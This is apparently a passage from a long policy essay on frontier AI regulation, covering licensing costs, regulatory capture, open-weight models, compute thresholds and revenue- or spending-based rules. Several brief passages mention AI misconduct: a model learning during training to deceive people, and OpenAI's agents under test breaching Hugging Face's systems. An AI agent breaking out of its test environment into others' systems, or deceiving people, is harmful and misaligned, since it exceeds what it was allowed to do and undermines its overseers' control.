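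Official estimates are not very reliable either. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divides the department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year among 15 companies to get 333 hours each. Trade groups called the total far too low. Estimates from language models ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year.

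The European figures are higher, but they mostly concern products other than frontier models. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the European Commission's estimate that its draft AI Act would add 6% to 10% to the cost of investing in high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites upper estimates for compliance of €400,000 per system and 17% of development costs. A €400,000 bill would be a significant expense for a start-up with revenue of €10 million. These figures are a good reason to worry about rules for ordinary AI products, but they are weak evidence about rules for frontier models.

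The cost of computing is also a much larger barrier for frontier developers than paperwork. New York's original bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models (DLA Piper, 2025). The invented $5 million is less than 5% of that spending. A newcomer that can raise $100 million for chips can probably raise enough to pay for legal work too.

Waiting is a more serious problem for a small company. A start-up might have $60 million in the bank, spend $10 million a month and have nothing to sell until its first model comes out. A three-month review would use up half its cash, and a six-month review would use up all of it. A large developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits. The review would therefore protect existing products from new ones even if officials treated every applicant alike.

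David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, made a version of this argument in August 2026 when he attacked a proposal for a body modelled on the private regulator of American stockbrokers. He expected the body to test and approve models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Those offices serve millions of drivers, but only a few companies build frontier models, so any delay would depend less on the queue than on how long each test took and whether the agency had a deadline.

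Standards can also favour whoever helps to write them. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Daniel Lyons (2026) adds that licensed products tend to become alike. If every model has to pass the same test, developers have fewer ways to make theirs different. This is probably a small loss if the test covers only pathogens and cyberattacks, and a much larger one if it covers a model's general behaviour.

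### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight developers publish a model's weights, so other people can run and alter the model on their own computers. The developers cannot monitor the use of these copies, repair them remotely or switch them off. They therefore cannot comply with a rule that requires any of this, however much money they have.

The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, made this complaint about the New York bill. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The AI Alliance's *RAISE Act Campaign* argues that an open-weight developer could not assess every smaller model that strangers distill from its own, and that the law would leave the market to a few proprietary models. A coalition letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* objects that developers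 would have to anticipate how third parties might misuse applications built on their models.

Legislators can avoid part of the problem by requiring steps that a developer can take before it publishes the weights, such as testing the model and reporting the results. The shutdown requirement in SB 1047's final text covered only copies under the developer's control. SB 53 dropped the requirement, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

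Any serious licence would still protect some companies from competition. If a model can help someone make a weapon, a company can block suspicious users when it runs the model on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights. An agency that refused to license open models for this reason would protect companies with closed models, but it would have a safety reason for the refusal. Besides pointing out who would profit, opponents of such a rule need to argue that open models are worth the extra danger, or that the danger is small.

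### Whether the exemptions last

Future amendments to frontier laws are a greater risk to small companies than the current laws are, though most amendments so far have helped them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million after opponents complained. New York replaced its test of spending on computing with the same revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

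California also made the exemption harder to remove. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change which developers the bill covered. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

The exemption is incomplete because a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report on it. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It closely resembles the fact sheet that Andreessen Horowitz proposed three months later, so the firm has little basis for calling it a threat to start-ups.

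Inflation will lower a fixed limit in real terms. At 3% a year, $500 million in ten years will buy what $372 million buys today. A company of that size would still be large, and Congress or a state could index the limit to prices.

The duties in these laws and bills give more support to Friedman's prediction that weak controls grow into strong ones. Illinois went further than California by requiring audits, and the FRONTIER Act would go further still. But so far legislators have reserved the heaviest new duties for the largest companies, which is the opposite of what a cartel would want.

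A licensing law might not exempt small companies. Jayapal's charter proposal, for example, would require even small companies to get permission, so a start-up could face both the $5 million cost and the wait. The argument about market entry is therefore much stronger against her plan than against a disclosure law that exempts companies below a revenue limit.

### Evidence from licensed trades and airlines

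Studies of licensed occupations broadly support Friedman. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung, in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), compared workers on either side of state borders where one state licensed an occupation and its neighbour did not. Licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by an average of 17% to 27%. An older study of Illinois, *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, found convincing informal evidence that the trades ran their licensing laws to raise practitioners' incomes.

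Licences can also improve quality. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas tried to account for this in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), using differences between states to estimate how licensing changes wages, employment and what customers are willing to pay. Customers valued the better service enough to offset about 80% of the higher prices, but workers and customers together still lost about 12% of the benefit they would otherwise have got from the occupation.

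These results concern trades in which a licence requires months or years of training from every entrant. The cost is very high compared with what a new barber earns, and there is no exemption for barbers with few customers. Very few of the licensed trades could cause a disaster that spread beyond their customers, so the studies also provide no evidence on whether licensing prevents such disasters, which is the main benefit that supporters expect from licensing AI.

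Opponents of AI licensing also cite the history of airline regulation. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk airlines in 40 years. The board strongly protected incumbents, but it mainly regulated fares and routes rather than safety, and an applicant had to show that the public needed another airline.

Congress ended the economic controls on airlines in 1978 but kept the safety certificates. New airlines soon entered the market, including People Express, which began flying in 1981. A licence that requires proof of safety therefore need not keep new companies out, as long as officials cannot also consider whether the market has room for them. Safety certificates seem a closer precedent for frontier models than the board's economic controls, although a safety test can still be slow or expensive.

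### Europe's data-protection law

The most useful recent evidence on technology companies comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how organisations collect and use personal data since May 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. A model of demand and entry implied that, in the long run, users would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. That estimate did not include the value of better privacy. The findings on disappearing and new apps rest mainly on a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the app market might have contributed to the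 declines.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares investment in European and American ventures. Between July 2017 and September 2018, European ventures had about 18% fewer weekly deals than the American trend would have predicted, and the average deal was about 40% smaller. The study covers only four months after enforcement began, when investors may have been waiting to see how strict officials would be.

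For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside companies supplied tools such as advertising and visitor statistics to more than 27,000 websites. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes in supplier use and concentration had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

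As the GDPR showed, a well-meant law can quickly help the large companies it was partly aimed at. However, the GDPR applies to organisations of almost every size, with only minor concessions for small ones. Its effects are therefore a warning about licensing every AI developer, but weak evidence about SB 53, which does not apply to most app makers and start-ups.

### What AI companies have asked for

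If licensing protects large companies, they should generally support it, and in 2023 some did. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed licences for highly capable models the same month. Lyons does not doubt that Altman's fears were sincere, but he quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who joked that utilities had often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition".

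Other large companies disagreed. IBM's representative at the same hearing wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI, and Google soon argued against a single AI regulator. Altman said regulators should leave models below a capability threshold alone, which would have exempted most of the rivals a cartel would want to stop. By 2025, when OpenAI was richer and better able to afford a licence, he had turned against pre-approval. He may have changed his mind about its merits, or a new administration may have made it possible to avoid regulation entirely.

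Large AI developers disagreed over SB 1047 in 2024, which makes the fight hard to explain by incumbents' interests alone. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave the amended version qualified support, and Elon Musk, who owned a competing developer, backed it outright. People who believe in regulatory capture can reply that the bill covered only very expensive models, so it would have exposed large developers to lawsuits without keeping small companies out. That reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it accepts that a frontier law can burden incumbents more than start-ups.

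The pattern was similar in 2025. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded changes. The AI Alliance, which fought the New York bill, includes IBM, Meta and Oracle, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. According to New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025), the bill's sponsors answered complaints about the burden by pointing out that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had voluntarily accepted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Their answer shows that large companies can manage such rules, which Stigler's followers already accepted.

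By 2026 the leading developers were more willing to accept binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois audit law, and OpenAI proposed mandatory testing. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

### Sacks's charge

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. He wanted Congress to require transparency and outside audits, and he wanted the government to help competitors discuss the pace of development without breaking antitrust law. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down.

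Sacks replied on 13 September in a post that Townhall (2026) reprinted. He told the two men to go ahead, because their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, and to replace product liability with an approval process. He said METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent. If they refused to slow down without their preferred rules, he wrote, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

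His best point is that a company frightened by its own model can hold it back without a law, as Anthropic had done with Mythos in April. His complaint about METR also deserves an answer. If a law gave one evaluator a privileged role, and that evaluator's funders owned shares in the companies it judged, there would be an obvious conflict of interest.

Sacks's test for capture does not work. A company might refuse to slow down alone because its rival would take its customers, whether or not it wanted a cartel. Sacks says the two companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence, but an agreement between competitors to hold back a product can violate antitrust law, so Amodei had a legitimate reason to want the government involved. He would have had the same reason if he wanted a cartel, so any antitrust exemption should be narrow.

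The Townhall column supports Sacks by arguing that audits are a fixed cost that Anthropic can absorb and a start-up can't. It names Meta as the competitor most at risk and says Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic has never had a profitable year. Meta can afford an audit, so if a federal approval process threatened it, the reason would be its open models.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, is better evidence of what the company wanted. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the bill would let evaluators certify themselves and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*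 reports that developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

The draft proposes cheap audits, so it is unlikely to be an attempt to bankrupt rivals with compliance costs. It looks much more like an attempt to protect Anthropic from the government, which had suspended the company's models in June. The draft would require Commerce to go to a judge, override state laws on frontier models, and stop every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said the section on state law was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

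### Capture by keeping rules away

Stigler's theory is about industries that acquire regulation, but a company can also use political influence to prevent or weaken it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this corrosive capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which he edited with David Moss. The idea fits much of what has happened in AI policy at least as well as the cartel account does. For example, the super PAC network that opposed Bores has received money from Andreessen and Horowitz and from the president of OpenAI, the company whose request for licences started the argument.

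Free-market writers could answer that resisting a bad rule is not capture. That is true, but the charge of capture then depends on whether the rule is bad, and supporters of licensing can likewise defend Altman's testimony by arguing that licensing is a good rule. It makes little sense to presume selfish motives only when a company lobbies for a law.

The changes to SB 53 show both kinds of influence. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million helped mid-sized companies. Removing the independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million mainly helped the largest ones. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fell from 0.1% of revenue to 0.01%.

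## Regulating use instead of development, and the dispute over compute thresholds

Andreessen Horowitz wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI and leave development alone, so that rules on building models don't keep start-ups out of the market. Legislators in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento have written rules for developers anyway, mostly using training-compute thresholds to decide which models to cover. Some people who want to regulate frontier developers also criticize these thresholds.

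### Punishing misuse and leaving the tool alone

Perault (2025) gives the firm's reasons in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He argues that if somebody uses a hammer to hurt a person, the law punishes the attacker, and no separate law dictates how to make hammers. The internet's basic protocols carried no special legal duties either, but anyone who broke the law with them was still responsible. The argument depends on models being general tools. The same model can draft a contract or a fraudulent email, and its developer cannot know in advance which one a user will request.

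Perault adds that a law about the mathematics behind a model does not change whether a fraudster who uses AI goes to prison. He prefers enforcing existing law, which has no exception for AI, and accepts that prosecutors may need technical training.

The firm also presents model-building as research. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, an interview recorded after California passed SB 53, investing partner Guido Appenzeller asks lawmakers to leave "the scientists and researchers" alone until a product reaches the market. Some opponents of regulation go further and compare research to speech. They argue that a training method is an idea and that publishing a model's weights is like publishing a paper. American courts have treated some source code as protected speech, but they might not treat a model the same way.

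The comparison works better for ideas than for activities. An American biologist may publish a paper about anthrax without permission, but must register with the federal government to keep the bacterium in a laboratory, because it could escape. A company that manufactures explosives needs a federal licence, regardless of how its customers use them. The history of technology regulation is therefore more mixed than Perault's examples suggest. Legal tradition can't settle whether a frontier model is more like a hammer or a stick of dynamite, because that depends on the model itself.

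In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan criticize one version of regulating use. HB 1709, a Texas bill, would have made companies write a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI system that could materially affect a person's access to work, banking or similar services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, which by their own account the bill exempted, but a larger employer would have had the same problem.

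This is a good argument against requiring paperwork for every use of AI, but it does not apply to Perault's proposal, which would punish people who do harm and place no requirements on an employer who merely posts an advertisement.

### Harm before the first customer

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a better objection to regulating use alone, which is that a developer can cause harm before it has any customers. A model might learn during training to deceive people, and its eventual users would be unlikely to notice. A developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, or guard a powerful new algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it.

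The paper appeared in July 2025, and the breach of Hugging Face a year later was a real case of harm from development itself. OpenAI's agents were still being tested, so no customer had misused them.

The breach also undermines some of the firm's earlier reassurance. Appenzeller said in the interview that models could perhaps work alone for minutes or hours on very simple tasks but fell "flat on their face" on anything more complex. He found the idea of AI taking over the world "kind of funny". A break-in at one company is very far from a takeover, but it is more complex than the tasks he said models could handle.

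Opponents of development rules can still argue that existing law covers such a case, because breaking into computers is already a federal crime. But the main federal statute punishes people who gain access intentionally, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict a company that intended only to run a test. Hugging Face could sue, though there is also disagreement over whether developers should pay for such harm.

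A more promising reply is that testing a model is a use of it, and that the developer is the user. This is consistent, but it concedes that the firm's principle doesn't rule out a law requiring developers to isolate their tests, since such a law would regulate a use. Only training would remain off limits to regulation, and even there the boundary is unclear, because developers now train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks with real software.

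Opponents can also point out that most of the proposed rules would not have prevented the breach. A safety report published on launch day comes too late, as does a release permit. A compute threshold determines whether a company has duties, but it doesn't help the company keep an agent inside a test. California's law does cover risks that arise before release. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as given in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes risks from a frontier model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". But the definition excludes a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage.

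This last reply seems correct. The breach is strong evidence that the law should cover how developers test and secure their models, but much weaker evidence for licensing their release.

Appenzeller also argues that criminals can download capable models from China or Europe regardless of American law. This is a fair objection to a rule meant to keep a capability away from criminals, but it also weakens his own remedy, because American prosecutors often cannot reach criminals abroad. The argument does not apply to accidents during an American developer's own tests.

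### How to count training computation

A law on development needs some way to decide whom it covers, and lawmakers have mostly chosen training computation. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it reads text in small pieces, called tokens, and tries to predict the next one. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. That gives a simple estimate:

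training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 40,000 chips for about 13 weeks. It would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

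Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, explain why the amount of computation used in training is a suitable measure for lawmakers. A developer plans the size of its model and dataset before training, so it can estimate the computation and know in advance whether the law will apply. A cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or the data. A developer that cuts computation to avoid a law, without changing its methods, gets a worse model.

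Computation is also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million for computing alone, assuming optimistic rental prices. A threshold at that level exempts nearly every university and small company.

Training computation also tracks capability, though only roughly. More computation reliably makes a model better at predicting text, which usually brings more useful abilities, and a more capable model can do more harm. Heim and Koessler admit that each of these links is loose and call training computation a "very crude proxy for risk".

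### The figures in the law

Two numbers dominate the debate:

| Law or bill | Training computation | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities or impact | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked |
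| California's SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations | Computing cost above $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties only above $500 million of annual revenue | In force |

The American order required companies to tell the government about large training runs, the results of safety tests and the security of their model weights. In Europe, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose that risk.

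No government has given a scientific reason for either number. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that most supporters of SB 1047 defended 10^26 as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That is a sensible goal for a legislature, but it makes the number a guess about timing rather than a point at which models become dangerous.

The laws also differ in what computation they count. The preamble to the European Act includes computation used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and for generating artificial training data. California's law also counts later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Heim and Koessler would count only the initial large run, called pre-training, because companies fine-tune the same model many times and would otherwise have to keep remeasuring it.

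Ball and Ramakrishnan list cases where training compute is harder to count. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, it is unclear whether the lost compute counts. A model that keeps learning after release might never have a final total. They worry that each state would answer such questions differently, so a company could be a frontier developer in one state but not in another.

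### Better algorithms and faster chips

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If efficiency improved threefold every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, or falling nearly threefold a year. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

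Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a much lower figure for small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They retrained models with and without well-known improvements, which explained less than a 10-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. From other studies, they estimated that improvements they had not tested added less than another 10-fold. The total is under 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the remaining gain came from a change of design that helps large models far more than small ones. The table uses these estimates for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today:

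| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computation needed after three years | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |

Even on the lowest estimate, a fixed threshold stops covering models with a given capability within a few years. The cost of training such models falls faster than the computation they require, because chips also become cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If efficiency also triples each year, a model that cost $70 million to train would cost about $1 million three years later.

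Andreessen Horowitz makes the opposite complaint, that a fixed number will cover too many people. Appenzeller calls any number in a law a "time bomb", because the fastest AI chips have become about a thousand times faster in ten years. He expects a hobbyist will eventually be able to cross the threshold at home.

This could happen, though not soon. At the speed he gives for Nvidia's H100, 4 quadrillion operations a second, one chip would need about 800 years to perform 10^26 operations. A chip a thousand times faster would need almost ten months. Legislators would have a decade to change the threshold, and California's law would spare the hobbyist its heaviest duties anyway, because the hobbyist would not have $500 million in revenue.

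Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time, and faster chips are a reason to raise it. The right direction depends on which danger concerns the legislature. If it fears one particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. If it fears surprises from models more capable than any before them, the threshold should rise as frontier models use more compute. Heim and Koessler read the European Act as addressing the second concern, because it refers to the capabilities of "the most advanced" models.

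European governments have mostly wanted to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, and that AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it had still not committed itself by April 2026, when tens of models were about to pass 10^25. The slow response supports Perault's doubt that lawmakers can keep such a number current, even when they have given officials an easy way to update it.

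### Distillation and computation after training

A developer can also stay under a threshold by distilling a larger model. Suppose a model with 1 trillion parameters took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. Using it to generate 1 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, takes 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on those tokens and 9 trillion others takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The smaller model's total, including the operations used to generate the synthetic data, is 3.2 × 10^24, less than a third of the European threshold.

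Counting the compute used to train the teacher would put the student over the compute threshold, but it would also do so for every small model distilled from a large one. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the European Act has a remedy, because the Commission can also classify a model by its test performance. California has no equivalent, so a student trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model there, however capable it is.

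Appenzeller also argues that a start-up adapting an open model for lawyers may not know how much computation the original took, because the developer never published the figure. He concludes that legislators cannot draw a clear line, but SB 1047 and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines both set one that would exclude such a start-up. SB 1047 would have covered a company that fine-tuned a covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million. The guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original's computation.

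Computation spent after pre-training is harder for a threshold to account for. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering and released in September 2024, weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Such a model does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer, so its ability depends partly on computation that no training threshold counts. They believe that o1-mini, a much smaller version, would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold, although it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

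The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used its V3 model as the basis for R1, a reasoning model that came close to o1 in early 2025. DeepSeek reported that V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

*Beyond Training*, a survey of this debate by Ansari (2026), finds that the existing thresholds all apply to computation used in training, and none to computation used when the model is run. Ansari suggests that a capability that normally takes 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons for longer, though this hundredfold reduction is a possibility and not a measurement. Whoever runs the model has to pay for the extra computation each time, which matters for policy because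 a company with a large data centre can afford it more easily than a lone criminal can.

### Is a crude filter good enough?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the most comprehensive case against compute thresholds. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called them shortsighted and likely to fail. Her main evidence was that small models kept overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with only 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon, an open model with 180 billion.

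The Falcon comparison is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it sounds, because training computation depends on the number of tokens as well as parameters. Meta trained its small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Llama therefore took about a fifth of Falcon's computation, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. A fivefold reduction is still important, but both models were far below either legal threshold, so the comparison provides little evidence about models at the frontier.

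She also argued that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token, but particular skills often improve much less smoothly. This is a strong objection to treating 10^26 as the start of danger, though using the number only to choose which models to examine does not require such a prediction.

Hooker is also right that a badly defined threshold can be easy to avoid. The American order applied its lower limit to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could escape it by keeping such data just under half of the total. At least one biological model had already exceeded that limit sixfold without seeming notably more dangerous than earlier ones.

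Some of her measurement problems are simpler to solve than she suggests. She asks how to count operations for a model such as DeepSeek's V3, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Counting all 671 billion parameters for every token would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold. But the computer never performed most of those operations, so a law that counts operations gives the lower figure.

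Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for. They want to use computation as a first filter to pick out a few models for closer examination. Tests of each model's capabilities would then determine which precautions its developer has to take. They compare this with how the American environmental regulator checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before beginning a full risk assessment. The European Union likewise gives online platforms extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users, without claiming that platforms become dangerous at exactly that number.

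As of the end of 2026, both sides' arguments need some correction. Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pre-training to be gradual and unlikely to let a model skip several generations, but OpenAI released o1 within months. They also advised regulators to ignore fine-tuning because it usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that all post-training used 10% to 20% of total computation, and many observers expected that share to grow. Advice to count only pre-training now looks out of date.

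Hooker's objection that the American threshold caught no existing model is also out of date. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 had passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. But Epoch also estimated that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model, which supports Hooker's warning that models trained with less computation can outperform those trained with more.

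She instead proposed a threshold that moves automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, only one of them computation, and examine the top 5% to 10%. This would keep up with progress, but the number of models examined would rise with the number of unimportant ones released. If developers release 200 models in a year, the top 5% is 10 models. Another 200 trivial variants would raise that to 20, though the danger would not have changed. Developers also could not know before training whether a model would be examined, as they can with a computation threshold, and this is one of the main advantages of using computation.

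The case for using training compute as a first filter is weaker but still holds. Training compute still identifies most of the companies that build frontier models, because those companies train very large models as well as small ones. It is much worse at identifying which of their models are dangerous. Ansari reports a similar view across the recent literature, that thresholds are useful for initial screening but not sufficient on their own.

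This defence gives little support to licensing. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger less costly duties. Wrongly requiring a safety report might cost a company a few hundred thousand dollars, while wrongly delaying a valuable model by three months could cost its users billions. A legislature that wants pre-approval would therefore need a better reason to delay a model than the size of its training run.

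### Market impact or research spending

If a law must exempt some companies, Andreessen Horowitz would rather base the exemption on their revenue than on how much computation they use. Perault calls this a threshold based on impact instead of inputs. Revenue shows that people are using a product, and a company with enough revenue can afford lawyers. A revenue threshold also becomes outdated far more slowly than a compute threshold, because inflation is slower than progress in chips.

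The firm accepts that even revenue is an imperfect threshold. Appenzeller mentions a company with only tens of employees that reached annualized revenue of $500 million after about 15 months of sales. That revenue would put it in the same category as Google under California's law. Perault would prefer laws on harmful use that apply to companies of every size, with exemptions as his second choice.

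A revenue test suits his aim of protecting start-ups, but it can miss danger. Appenzeller says that some of the firm's start-ups spent $100 million on training within their first 12 months. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that would pay for more than 10^26 operations, so such a company could train a frontier-scale model before it had earned anything. Safe Superintelligence, in which the firm has invested, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. A revenue test would exempt a company like that when its mistakes would be hardest for outsiders to see.

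Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose entity-based regulation, which imposes duties on a company because of its size or spending, not because of a particular model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say the figure is only an illustration, and that a legislature could count spending on computing alone. They expect any such rule to cover a handful of companies, since they estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers.

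They compare frontier developers to banks rather than drug makers. American law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory. It regulates many banks as companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A frontier developer keeps updating its models, combines them with other software and uses them in its own research, so a review of one model at one moment can miss a great deal. The breach of Hugging Face fits this argument well, because the failure lay in how a company ran its tests.

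Their rule also has gaps. It depends on what counts as general-purpose AI research, and a large technology company could argue for years about which engineers to include. It would also miss a developer that found a much cheaper method. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, which excludes staff and earlier experiments.

A few invented cases show how the tests differ. Each column applies one test alone:

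| Case | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | AI research above $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's flagship model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same developer's small reasoning model | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory that spends $3 billion a year, trains a huge model and sells nothing | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Popular app with $600 million of revenue, built on other companies' models | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
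| Small company that distils a capable model for $5 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A test based on research spending gives the most sensible results in the first four rows. Legislators have so far preferred to combine tests, as in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Combining tests protects small businesses but lets the laboratory with no sales avoid the heaviest duties.

None of the tests covers the small company in the last row. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover thousands of harmless developers, and there will be more companies like it as algorithms improve. Officials could test its model's capabilities, but they would first have to know the model existed. Perault's approach of punishing misuse may be the only one a government can realistically enforce against such developers.

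## Should developers be liable for harm done with their models?

Punishing people who misuse AI doesn't compensate their victims. A fraudster or hacker rarely has enough money to pay for the damage, while the company that built the model may have billions. Opponents of licensing disagree about whether that company should pay.

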